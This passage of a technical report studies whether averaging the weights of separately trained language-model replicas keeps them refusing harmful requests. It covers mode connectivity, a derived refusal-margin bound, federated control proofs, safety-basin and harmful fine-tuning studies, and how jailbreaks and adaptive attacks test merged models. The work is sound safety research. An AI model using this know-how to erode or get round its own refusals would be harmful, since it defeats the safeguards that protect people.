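If the swapped order is the problem, swapping the units back should solve it. In the toy example, reordering B's units turns B into A, so their average is also A. For real networks, Ainsworth and colleagues search for the reordering of one model's units that brings its weights closest to the other's. Finding the best reordering is computationally intractable in general, but their approximate method takes seconds to a few minutes.

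With this method, they connected two separately trained ResNets without a barrier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but a barrier remained on ImageNet. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) points out that the CIFAR-10 result depended on a particular form of normalisation and on networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that, even without reordering, widening the models steadily improves their average until it matches the originals.

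Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect. Standard training does not seem to produce such pairs, so they conclude that connectivity comes from the training procedure rather than the architecture. Knowing the architecture is therefore not enough to guarantee how an average of two networks will behave.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have more symmetries than a simple layered network. One can reorder their attention heads, the parallel components that move information between positions in the text. One can also rotate the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, if every layer's weights change to compensate. Aligning two models only by reordering their units does not correct for a difference in this rotation.

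In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of alignment on image transformers and six-layer GPT-2-style language models, all trained separately from scratch. They measured barriers as increases in loss.

| Alignment before averaging | Image transformers, CIFAR-10 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Match units by their activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
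| Match weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learn the alignment, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learn the alignment, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.41 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 4.35 multiplies a language model's perplexity by about 77, and a barrier of 0.41 multiplies it by about 1.5. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) improved on this by transforming both models instead of one. It reports nearly no barrier for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions.

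Learned alignment makes the averaged model perform well on whatever loss the search minimises. These studies minimised the ordinary training loss, so their results support averaging for general ability but do not show that the averaged model refuses what both original models refused.

### What a low loss leaves open

A loss barrier is measured using the mean loss over many test examples, and harmful requests may be a tiny share of them. Suppose one example in 10,000 is a harmful request, and averaging the replicas raises the loss on those examples by 5 while leaving the others unchanged. The mean loss then rises by only 0.0005, too little to count as a barrier, even though the model may have stopped refusing.

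Bürgin and colleagues study weight changes that barely affect a network on the inputs it normally receives but can change it substantially on others. Two replicas could therefore agree on ordinary text and be well connected there, yet process an unusual jailbreak prompt differently. Measuring the loss on ordinary text would not detect this.

Checking pairs of models is also not enough when averaging more than two. Suppose the safe set is the whole plane except for a disc of radius 0.5, and three replicas form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2 around the disc's centre. Each side stays at least 0.577 from the centre, so every average of two replicas is safe, but the equal average of all three is the centre, which is unsafe. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) raises the related concern that when models are aligned to the mean of several others, that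 mean is not guaranteed to have a low loss.

### A lower bound on the refusal margin

A condition for refusal itself has to use the refusal margin instead of the loss. We derived the bound below for this report, and it is not a published result about language models. It starts from a standard smoothness inequality, which Tron and colleagues state as a lemma: if the second derivative of a function f is at most μ along a line, then f(t) ≤ f(0) + f′(0)t + (μ/2)t².

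Let m(θ) be the refusal margin on one fixed prompt. Suppose that m has curvature at most β, meaning that its second derivative with respect to distance is at most β everywhere on the straight lines from the average θ̄ to the replicas.

1. Apply the inequality along the line from θ̄ to replica i: m(θᵢ) ≤ m(θ̄) + ∇m(θ̄)·(θᵢ − θ̄) + (β/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖².
2. Take the mean over all n replicas. The differences θᵢ − θ̄ sum to zero, so the gradient term disappears. The mean of the squared distances is the consensus distance Ξ².
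3. Rearrange the result:

m(θ̄) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ m(θᵢ) − (β/2)Ξ².

The averaged model's margin is thus at least the replicas' mean margin minus a penalty for their spread. For example, suppose every replica has a margin of m = 2 and β = 0.5. If Ξ² = 4, the penalty is 1 and the average keeps a margin of at least 1, so it refuses. If Ξ² = 9, the penalty is 2.25 and the lower bound is −0.25, so the average may still refuse, but this is not guaranteed. The lower bound reaches zero at Ξ² = 8, or 2m/β in general.

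The bound is exact for the swapped units. On the prompt with h = 2 and b = 0, both networks have a margin of 1. The squared distance between their weights is 12, so each lies at a squared distance of 3 from the average, and Ξ² = 3. The margin along the line between them is 2(1 − 2λ)² − 1, and its second derivative with respect to distance is 4/3. The bound is therefore 1 − (2/3) × 3 = −1, which equals the average's margin.

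The same argument works for unequal weights wᵢ if weighted means replace ordinary ones. It therefore also applies to the partial averages in gossip, each of which has its own spread.

If the margin is linear in the weights, β is zero and the penalty disappears, so the average's margin equals the mean margin however far apart the replicas are. If three replicas have margins of 3, 3 and −1, their average has a margin of 5/3 and refuses, although one replica complies. Under linearity, the average can also comply more often than the replicas do, as in the earlier example where each replica complied on five prompts and the average complied on ten. Linearity is a reasonable approximation only if training changes the weights so little that the model's outputs change almost in proportion to the weight changes.

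The bound also links safety to the settings of distributed training. Kong and colleagues estimated that the consensus distance Ξ² settles at a level proportional to the square of the learning rate. If β stayed the same, halving the learning rate would then cut the penalty to a quarter. More frequent averaging would also reduce the penalty.

### Why the curvature of real models is unknown

Using the bound requires a value for β, which may have to be tiny for large models. In one run by Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, the weight distance reached 145. If every replica were that far from the average, Ξ² would be about 21,000, and a margin of 2 would be guaranteed to survive only if β were below about 0.0002. No one has established that β is that small for a language model.

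The first difficulty is finding a margin smooth enough to have a curvature. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed models' weights step by step and scored their answers as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. These scores stayed level over some distance and then collapsed, while measures based on probabilities changed smoothly. A usable margin would therefore have to come from probabilities, for example the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer. Such a margin may not always match a judge's verdict on the full response.

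Curvature also depends on direction. Chen and colleagues found that modest steps in random directions did little harm, while a short step in the worst direction destroyed the model's abilities. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes, depending on the data. A β that bounds the curvature in every direction would therefore probably be too large to guarantee anything.

The bound depends only on the curvature along the lines that lead to the replicas, which might be much smaller. Measuring the margin at several points on each line gives an estimate of this curvature, but it could miss a sharp bend between points. Anyone who can make these measurements can also test the averaged model directly, which is simpler and more reliable. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding which quantities matter than for certifying a particular model.

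Finally, the bound needs a separate margin and curvature for each prompt. The mean margin over a list of prompts is not enough, because a mean of 1 over two prompts could come from margins of 3 and −1. The bound guarantees that the averaged model refuses every prompt p on a list only if Ξ² is below the smallest value of 2mₚ/βₚ on that list, where mₚ is the replicas' mean margin on prompt p and βₚ is the curvature. An adaptive attack looks for prompts with small margins, so its prompts may have no useful guarantee even if a static list does.

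### Averaged controllers

Control theory has a proved guarantee for repeated averaging under a nonconvex safety constraint. A controller reads the state x of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses an input u. In the simplest setting, the state follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and the controller applies uₜ = −Kxₜ for some matrix K, so xₜ₊₁ = (A − BK)xₜ. The closed-loop matrix A − BK is called stable if all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, which makes any disturbance die out.

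Here K plays the part of the model's weights and stability the part of refusal. The set of stabilising controllers need not be convex. Suppose two controllers for the same machine give the closed-loop matrices

M₁ = [[0, a], [0, 0]] and M₂ = [[0, 0], [a, 0]], with a > 0.

Both matrices have only the eigenvalue 0, so each is stable for every a and brings the state to zero within two steps. Their mean is [[0, a/2], [a/2, 0]], with eigenvalues a/2 and −a/2, so it is stable only if a < 2. At a = 3, some disturbances grow by 50% at every step.

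In a machine with B equal to the identity matrix and A = [[0, a], [a, 0]], each of two quantities amplifies the other. Each controller breaks this feedback loop by cutting a different link. Their average only halves the strength of both links, so the loop stays closed and the averaged controller can fail. This is only an analogy, but averaging two language models that refuse through different internal mechanisms could fail in a similar way.

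### How FedLQR keeps every average stable

Wang, Toso and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Learning with Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems*, study a fleet of similar machines, such as robots from one manufacturer, that learn a common controller. Each machine i has its own matrices A⁽ⁱ⁾ and B⁽ⁱ⁾. The goal is a low average cost, where the cost adds up the squared size of states and inputs over time, with fixed weightings. Their algorithm, FedLQR, repeats three steps:

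1. A server sends the current controller Kₙ to every machine.
2. Each machine improves its copy with several gradient steps on its own cost.
3. The server averages the machines' changes, multiplies the mean change by a global step size and adds it to Kₙ.

The new controller is the plain average of the local ones when the global step size is 1, and a weighted average of the local ones and Kₙ when the step size is smaller.

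Wang, Toso and colleagues prove that every averaged controller stabilises every machine if the starting controller K₀ does, the machines are similar enough and the step sizes are small enough. When the machines estimate their gradients from trial runs, the result holds with high probability and also covers the local controllers between averages. The cost on each machine approaches that machine's own optimum, to within a gap that grows with the square of a measure of how much the machines differ.

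The proof does not use a convex safe set. It uses the set G⁰ of controllers whose excess cost on every machine is at most a fixed multiple of K₀'s excess cost. An unstable controller has infinite cost, so every controller in G⁰ is stable on every machine. The induction starts with Kₙ in G⁰ and shows that Kₙ₊₁ is in G⁰ too:

1. On G⁰, the costs and their gradients change at a bounded rate, so a small enough step has a predictable effect on the cost.
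2. Similar machines have similar gradients at the same controller. A direction that lowers the cost on one therefore also tends to lower it on the others.
3. Small local steps keep each machine's controller close to Kₙ, so the local gradients stay close to the gradients at Kₙ.
4. The averaged change therefore lowers the cost on every machine, which keeps Kₙ₊₁ in G⁰.

The first and third steps resemble the margin bound, since both combine a limit on drift with a limit on how fast behaviour changes. The second step adds the requirement that the replicas' updates point in similar directions during training. This is stronger than requiring each replica to be safe when the server averages them.

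The machines must also be similar. Wang, Toso and colleagues give the example of two machines with one-dimensional states, xₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + uₜ and xₜ₊₁ = −αxₜ + uₜ. If α = 1.5, the first needs a controller gain k between 0.5 and 2.5, and the second needs one between −2.5 and −0.5. No single gain stabilises both, and the average of the best gains, 1.5 and −1.5, is 0, which stabilises neither.

Even a small difference between the matrices can mean that no single gain stabilises both machines. If the machines follow xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + cuₜ and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − cuₜ, the first needs a positive gain and the second a negative one, however small c is. FedLQR rules out both examples by assuming a starting controller that stabilises every machine.

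### Noisy links and the comparison with language models

*Resilient Federated LQR over Noisy and Lossy Uplinks via Scalar Communication* (Rostami, Talebi and Kia, 2026) extended the stability guarantee to cases where machines' messages to the server are noisy or lost. The fleet uses the common controller during learning, so a corrupted update could make real machines unstable. In the paper's method, each machine estimates a gradient and sends it as a series of single numbers instead of one large message. Each number is the gradient's component along a random direction, which the server can recreate from a shared seed. A lost message therefore usually removes only part of a machine's contribution.

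With this way of encoding the gradient, every controller in the sequence provably stabilises all the machines with high probability. The average cost also converges to near its minimum, within a distance that depends on the differences between machines, the sampling error and the quality of the links. The result is stronger when the server receives more numbers relative to the number of entries in K.

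The machines all compute gradients from one common controller, and the server averages those gradients. No machine trains its own controller between rounds, so although the result shows that stability can survive bad communication, it does not extend FedLQR's guarantee to replicas that have drifted further apart.

Some conditions in these proofs have counterparts in language-model training. Developers can start all replicas from a model that already refuses, keep the learning rate low, average often, and give the replicas similar data so that their updates point in similar directions. If one replica trains on data that weaken refusal, its updates may not be similar enough to the others' to meet the proofs' condition, as happens with machines that differ too much.

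As Rostami and colleagues note, a finite average cost proves that the controller stabilises every machine, because a single unstable machine would make the average infinite. Language models have no counterpart to this infinite cost, since the training loss stays finite when a model stops refusing. Adding refusal examples to the training data makes the loss rise when refusals fail, but the average can still be low when refusals fail on a few prompts, and it covers only the prompts in the data.

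## Experiments that map refusal across weight space

Nobody knows the curvature of a language model's refusal margins, so only experiments can show how far its weights can move before it stops refusing. Researchers have changed weights at random, moved them in directions found by training, and tested points on the straight line between two safety-tuned models. They designed most of these experiments to explain why fine-tuning breaks refusal so easily, and few include an average of two models that both refuse.

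### Random changes and the safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four models: the chat versions of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, and Vicuna-7B. They moved each model along random directions in weight space, scaled so that a step of 0.1 changed each layer's weights by 10% of their norm. At each step they gave the model 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase.

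The attack success rate hardly changed close to the original weights, but beyond a certain distance it rose sharply and the models refused almost nothing. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin. All four models had one, and larger models had wider ones. The models still wrote fluent text after they stopped refusing, so a loss of language ability alone does not explain the rise.

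The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Peng and colleagues scored each basin by averaging 100 minus the attack success rate over the changed models they sampled. For Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, the score fell from 74.1 to 20.8 when they removed the default system prompt. An averaged model that refuses with a system prompt may therefore comply without it.

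Chen and colleagues found similar basins in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was as wide as the basin for general language ability, but in a Mistral model it was much narrower. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight of Qwen2.5-7B, and tested enough directions to conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the AdvBench result unchanged at that noise level.

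The two studies disagree about other abilities. Peng and colleagues found that scores in mathematics, history and policy fell gradually from the start, while Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too.

### An unsafe average that random changes miss

These random changes are large. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about 840. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained replicas of a smaller model that were at most 145 from their average in one run. This smaller distance does not necessarily mean that such replicas are well inside one another's basins.

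That does not follow, because the noise is spread over 7 billion dimensions and typically moves the model by only 0.01 along any one fixed direction. Random noise therefore barely tests the particular direction along which two replicas differ.

Suppose a model complies whenever one coordinate x₁ lies between −1 and 1, and refuses otherwise. Replica A has x₁ = 2, replica B has x₁ = −2, and their other weights are equal. Random noise of length 840 changes x₁ by about 0.01, so both replicas appear to be in the middle of a very large safety basin. But the replicas are only 4 apart, and their average complies because it has x₁ = 0.

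Nothing suggests that real safe sets contain such a wall. But one could exist even if every replica sat in a wide basin, so any test has to check weights along the directions in which the replicas differ.

### Directions found by training

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can move a model out of the basin. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on just 10 harmful examples, and its attack success rate on 520 AdvBench requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. When they trained on a mixture of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, the rate stayed close to zero. They also plotted the plane through the original model, a model fine-tuned only on the harmful examples and one fine-tuned on the mixture. Only the model trained on harmful examples alone had left the basin.

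Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuning directions for Qwen2.5-7B, scaled to the same length as their random changes. The direction towards Qwen's official long-context version behaved like a random one. The basin was narrower in the direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. In the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, safety fell rapidly while performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up, so the usual capability tests can miss a loss of refusal.

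In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defined the alignment direction as the weights of an aligned Llama-2-7B model minus those of its unaligned counterpart. The model stayed safe when its weights moved far in this direction, but it stayed safe for only a short distance in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They call this shape a narrow safety basin.

Harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. In Yang and colleagues' own comparison, random directions were also nearly at right angles to it, with a cosine of 0.0085, and random changes do little harm. The right angle therefore cannot be what makes an update harmful, contrary to their conclusion that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is dangerous in general.

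Their practical result is stronger. They fine-tuned on data with up to 20% harmful examples while penalizing the part of each update perpendicular to the alignment direction. Averaged over several proportions of harmful data, 4.1% of answers were unsafe, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the intended task was slightly better.

A curved safe region is a bigger problem for averaging than a narrow one. A long, thin ellipse is convex, so it contains the average of any replicas inside it, but a thin, banana-shaped region may not contain the average of two replicas near its ends. Yang and colleagues mapped the weights around a single aligned model, so their results don't show whether the safe region curves between replicas.

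### The edge of the basin and the margin bound

The refusal rate can change abruptly even when the refusal margin changes smoothly. Suppose the margin on one prompt is 1 − t²/4 at distance t from the original model. It is 0.75 at t = 1, 0.10 at t = 1.9 and −0.10 at t = 2.1. A judge that sees only the answers records a refusal at the first two distances and compliance at the third. Measuring the margin would therefore show the model approaching compliance before the refusal rate changes.

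Thresholding of this kind probably explains part of the step, since Chen and colleagues found smooth changes when they scored probabilities instead of answers. They argue that thresholding doesn't explain all of it. Inside the basin, a model's sentences often changed while its final answers stayed correct, even when it always chose the most likely next token.

If the margin itself falls steeply, the bound from the previous section becomes very weak. Suppose the margin drops from m to −m over a distance w and then levels off. Applying the smoothness inequality from the point where it levels off gives 2m ≤ (β/2)w², so the curvature β must be at least 4m/w². The bound guarantees refusal only if Ξ² is below 2m/β, which is then at most w²/2. For the guarantee to hold, the replicas' typical distance from their average must therefore be less than about 0.71w.

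This limit does not depend on the width of the basin. If the basin is 100 wide and its edge is 5 wide, the guarantee covers only replicas within about 3.5 of their average. The bound is tighter if the lines between the average and the replicas never cross an edge, because β then has to cover only the flat interior. But if we know that those lines stay inside the basin, we already know that the average is safe.

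### Straight lines between safety-tuned models

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, came closest to averaging replicas with different safety training. They trained very small transformers, with about three million parameters, on an artificial language. Each input contains a string of text symbols and two task symbols, which stand for operations the model has to apply to the string.

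The combination of tasks and text determines whether an input is unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training teaches the model to answer unsafe inputs with a special null symbol, which represents a refusal.

Jain and colleagues applied three kinds of safety training to the same instruction-tuned model: supervised training on the preferred answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and unlearning, which trains the model towards the preferred answers and away from the unsafe ones. The table gives results in per cent for the larger of two learning rates, with attack success in the last three columns.

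| Safety training | Plain unsafe inputs refused | One safe task, one unsafe task | Mixed safe and unsafe text | Task symbols absent from safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 99.6 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 99.9 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

All three models refused nearly every plain unsafe input, but they differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks that combine a safe and an unsafe task. Jain and colleagues then interpolated linearly between the models' weights and found the models linearly connected. Along the line from the supervised model to the unlearning model, the attack success rate fell slowly while accuracy on safe inputs held steady.

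This is encouraging, because models trained with three different objectives were still close enough to be averaged. But because the change is gradual, averaging a robust model with a weaker one loses some of the robustness.

Jain and colleagues also moved the supervised model's weights further in the direction they had taken from the instruction-tuned model. This made the model more resistant to attacks with little loss on safe inputs, but the same change did not help the DPO and unlearning models. The supervised model's weights had apparently moved in a useful direction but not far enough, and averaging them with the instruction-tuned model's weights would move them back.

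These models are more than a thousand times smaller than the chat models above. They refuse by producing a single symbol, whereas a real chat model has to recognise many kinds of request to refuse. The models also all started from the same weights. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with full-size models that all refuse.

Jain and colleagues extended one measurement to a real language model. They moved the weights of Llama-2-7B in a straight line towards those of its chat version and compared the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, for safe and unsafe requests. The two groups of activations moved steadily further apart along the line. Peng and colleagues tested refusal on the same line and found it almost constant near the chat model. Moving away from the chat model therefore shrinks the separation between safe and unsafe requests before it noticeably changes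 refusal.

### Shared and unshared knowledge

Averaging may affect what all replicas have learned differently from what only one has learned. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested this with shortcuts, which are simple rules that predict the right answer in the training data without understanding of the task. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted special symbols that revealed the label in part of the data.

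One shortcut depended on the order of two symbols, and another on which symbol appeared alongside a third "context" symbol. Zaman and colleagues trained each copy until it scored above 95% on a test of its own shortcut, then measured accuracy along the line between pairs of copies.

An equal average of a copy that had learned the order rule and one that had learned the context rule lost both shortcuts but kept its accuracy on ordinary reviews. When both copies had learned the context rule and each had also learned a rule of its own, the average kept the context rule with a small drop in accuracy and tended to lose the other two. An average of six copies, each with a different shortcut, scored near chance on all the shortcuts but did better than the individual copies on ordinary reviews.

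One explanation is dilution, since an equal average of six models keeps only a sixth of a change made by only one model. Zaman and colleagues also found that shared knowledge generally depends on similar weights in each copy, while unshared knowledge depends on different weights. They propose as a broad rule that an averaged model's score lies between the lowest and highest scores of its members. The rule does not always hold, and the network with swapped hidden units is a counterexample. If it did always hold for refusal, averages of safe replicas would always be safe.

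In *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) repeated the idea with image classifiers. They added small patches of colour or noise to photographs that revealed the correct class, and trained models separately from a common starting point. When one model had learned the colour patches and the other the noise patches, averaging quickly destroyed both skills. When both had learned the colour patches, averaging preserved the skill, though accuracy fell slightly around the midpoint between the two models.

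Hess and colleagues also merged two successive stages of one model's training. The shared skill did not dip, and accuracy on ordinary photographs reached 62.7%, higher than either model achieved before merging. Averaging checkpoints from one run may therefore be less damaging than averaging separate runs.

A skill can count as shared even if replicas did not inherit it from their common starting point. In both studies, the models learned the shared shortcut separately, and it survived averaging because they had learned the same rule. Two models that behave alike for different reasons are a harder case.

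Zaman and colleagues also tested this by pairing the model that used the context rule with one that relied on a single symbol, wherever it appeared. Both models scored perfectly on the test for the context rule, because the single-symbol rule also gives the right answers there. On the line between their weights, one rule abruptly replaced the other, and accuracy on the shortcut tests fell at that point. Much of this loss doesn't show up on the context test, because either rule is enough to pass it.

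Refusal could have the same problem. Suppose replica A refuses because it detects dangerous words, and replica B because it detects dangerous intent. Each feature adds 1.5 to its replica's refusal score, and a model refuses if its score is above 1. If scores are linear in the weights, each feature adds only 0.75 to the averaged model's score.

| Request | Replica A | Replica B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
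| Dangerous words and intent | 1.5, refuses | 1.5, refuses | 1.5, refuses |
| Dangerous intent in harmless words | 0, complies | 1.5, refuses | 0.75, complies |

The average passes a test of plain harmful requests but has lost B's ability to refuse disguised ones. Real networks are not linear, so their average might also fail to refuse some plain ones.

### Whether separately trained replicas share their refusal

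The available evidence suggests that replicas from the same base model refuse in similar ways. Chang and colleagues trained copies of a model on the same safety data in different orders, and the copies failed on nearly the same jailbreaks. The prompts that worked most often against one copy worked 99.4% as often against the other. Of 91 attack templates, the most effective one was the same for both copies in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% for models from separate pretraining runs.

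Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, so even unrelated models would fail on some of the same ones. To account for this, Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of each attack template and each harmful request. The gap in correlation between pairs of models that share a pretraining run and pairs that don't then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So the same combinations of template and request tend to succeed against copies of one base model. This makes a common mechanism plausible but does not prove it, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

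Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of fine-tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets and three random seeds. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

For each original chat model, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied each probe unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request about as well in all 138 versions as in the originals. At the last token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, while the others kept 87%.

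Fine-tuned versions of one chat model thus still represent harmfulness in a common way but differ in how strongly that representation leads to refusal. For the same model and dataset, compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by up to 26. Averaging such versions could preserve the common representation and still weaken refusal. Cao and colleagues did not average any models, and their versions all inherited refusal from an already aligned model, so the result is weaker evidence about replicas that each learn refusal separately.

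A similar direction in the activations does not guarantee similar behaviour either. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models before and after three rounds of fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, the direction associated with refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the original, and the model's refusal rate was 15%. With ER, a method that replays earlier examples, the cosine similarity was 0.72, but the refusal rate was 99%.

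The choice of seed mattered less there than in Cao and colleagues' work. With ordinary fine-tuning, the standard deviation of the attack success rate across seeds was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. The training recipe therefore seems to affect how much replicas differ in refusal.

### Where refusal sits in the weights

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) recounts the finding that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. Many weights in many layers contribute to that direction, so the finding doesn't show that a small, separate group of weights controls refusal. If one did, developers could average the other weights and leave that group alone.

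A single direction also does not cover every refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless requests lie along a different and less stable direction than refusals of harmful ones. Estimates of the direction for harmful requests from small random subsets were nearly the same, with a mean cosine of 0.96 to a reference direction. Averaging could therefore affect needless refusals and justified ones differently.

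In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched for a separate safety region in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the most important directions in the change that safety training had made to each weight matrix. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful examples and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions.

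The directions do not appear to be specific to safety, since they strengthened useful updates as well as harmful ones. Updates along them improved mathematics scores more than updates of the same size along random directions, and they also made harmful fine-tuning more harmful. In the reverse experiment, a model was trained on data with 20% harmful examples, and removing the safety-related directions from the resulting update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

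Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. They also report that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions. This can be consistent with the near-perfect probes of Cao and colleagues, because two groups can share most of their directions and still differ clearly along one. For example, points of the form (x, 1) and (x, −1) lie in the same plane, but the second coordinate separates them completely.

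Zong and colleagues tested the weights more directly by moving parts of an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart. They used one pair of Qwen-based models and one pair of Llama models. On 100 harmful requests that the aligned Qwen-based model refused and its counterpart answered, transplanting all the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, restored 61 refusals. Transplanting all the attention weights, which move information between tokens, restored only 8. The MLP transplant also caused needless refusals on 33 of 100 harmless requests selected in a similar way.

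Adding aligned weights did not always increase refusal. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and transplanted them one at a time, always adding the most helpful remaining block. On one set of 30 requests, the Qwen-based hybrid refused 24 with six aligned blocks but 19 with all seven. On the set of 100, refusals fell from 64 to 61. In five of the six original model and dataset combinations, at least one added block reduced refusal.

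Some of this may be chance, because the procedure picks the best combination at each step, which favours lucky results, and a difference of 3 requests in 100 is small. The counts also do not establish that the blocks interact, since one block could lower the refusal margin on certain prompts whatever the other blocks are. Each weight in the hybrids comes entirely from one model or the other, so they are not averages. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a mixture must refuse more when more of it comes from a safe model.

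### Limits of lines and perturbations

A line study tests only the points that researchers choose, so with 20 equal steps between two models, it can miss an unsafe stretch shorter than 5% of the line. This matters more for gossip, which produces many partial averages, than for a single merge, which its makers can test directly. Eight replicas have 19,448 possible averages even when mixing weights vary only in steps of 0.1.

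The small number of prompts is another limit. A model that refuses all 80 requests in a random sample could still fail to refuse up to 3.7% of requests of that kind, at 95% confidence. Searching for refusal phrases also introduces errors. Peng and colleagues noticed that the unaligned LLaMA2 model sometimes repeated the chat model's system prompt, which the search counted as a refusal.

Fixed prompts are especially misleading when they were designed to attack a different model. Peng and colleagues took six published jailbreaks designed for LLaMA2-7B-chat, four of which worked on the unchanged model. Some small random changes to the weights made the model much more resistant to them. The prompts depended on details of one set of weights, so their failure on other weights is weak evidence of greater safety. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could search for prompts that work on both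 the original model and several changed versions.

An averaged model could look safer than it is for the same reason. Jailbreaks found on its replicas might fail only because its weights are different, while a new search would find others that work. Only an adaptive attack on the averaged model itself can test for this.

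## Merging experiments in which every source model refuses

The most direct test of whether refusal survives averaging is to average models that all refuse the same harmful requests, then give those requests to the averaged model. No published study appears to have done this prompt by prompt with replicas of a language model. The closest studies found little or no loss of refusal from averaging itself, but most compared overall rates, which can hide changes on individual prompts.

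### The ideal test

An ideal test would have five steps:

1. Train several replicas from one base model with the same safety training, changing only the random seed.
2. Sample several answers from each replica to a long list of harmful requests, and keep the requests that every replica refuses.
3. Average the replicas' weights.
4. Sample new answers to the remaining requests from the averaged model and from every replica.
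5. Count the requests that the averaged model answers harmfully, and compare this number with the replicas' own new failures.

The replicas need new samples in step 4 because they may have refused some requests by chance. Suppose two replicas and their average each have a 5% chance of complying with any of 400 requests. If each replica answers every request once, both will refuse about 361 of them. The averaged model will then comply with about 18 of those 361, but so would either replica if sampled again, so these failures are not evidence that averaging weakened refusal.

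This kind of luck is common. Larsen found that the verdict changed between samples for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Chang and colleagues faced a similar problem when testing whether the jailbreaks that work best on one model also work on another. They used half of the first model's answers to choose the jailbreaks and the other half to measure their success on that model.

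Every replica needs its own test, because the same training recipe can produce different amounts of refusal. For this reason, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained five versions of each fine-tuned model.

The test should also include harmless requests. *LED-Merging* (2025) describes merged models that had a very low attack success rate because they repeated their instruction template or wrote confused text. One of these models solved only 6.2% of the problems in a programming test. Researchers should also run the same adaptive attack, with the same computing budget, on the averaged model and on every replica.

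### The paired comparison

Every model receives the same requests, so researchers can compare verdicts request by request. Suppose a replica complies with 40 of 400 requests (10%) and the averaged model with 48 (12%). Call a request a repair if the replica complied with it and the averaged model refuses it. The increase of 8 could come from 10 new failures and 2 repairs, or from 30 new failures and 22 repairs.

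The exact McNemar test uses only the verdicts that changed. Its p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. For 10 new failures against 2 changes in the other direction, it is 0.04, and for 30 against 22 it is about 0.33. The second split is weak evidence that the overall failure rate has risen, but it has three times as many new failures. If the replica shows far fewer than 30 new failures when it answers again, averaging has changed what the model refuses even though the rate is almost the same.

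Even if the averaged model refuses all of 400 randomly chosen requests, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. A model with that failure rate would refuse all 400 about 5% of the time.

Testing on more prompts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from training. *SafeEvo* (2026), which compares ways of choosing the weights to train for safety, uses four training seeds per condition to account for this uncertainty. To account for the choice of prompts, it repeatedly resamples its 159 prompts to see how much the difference between conditions varies. A test of averaging would similarly need several sets of replicas, because results from one averaged model are weak evidence about another.

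### Averages of training seeds

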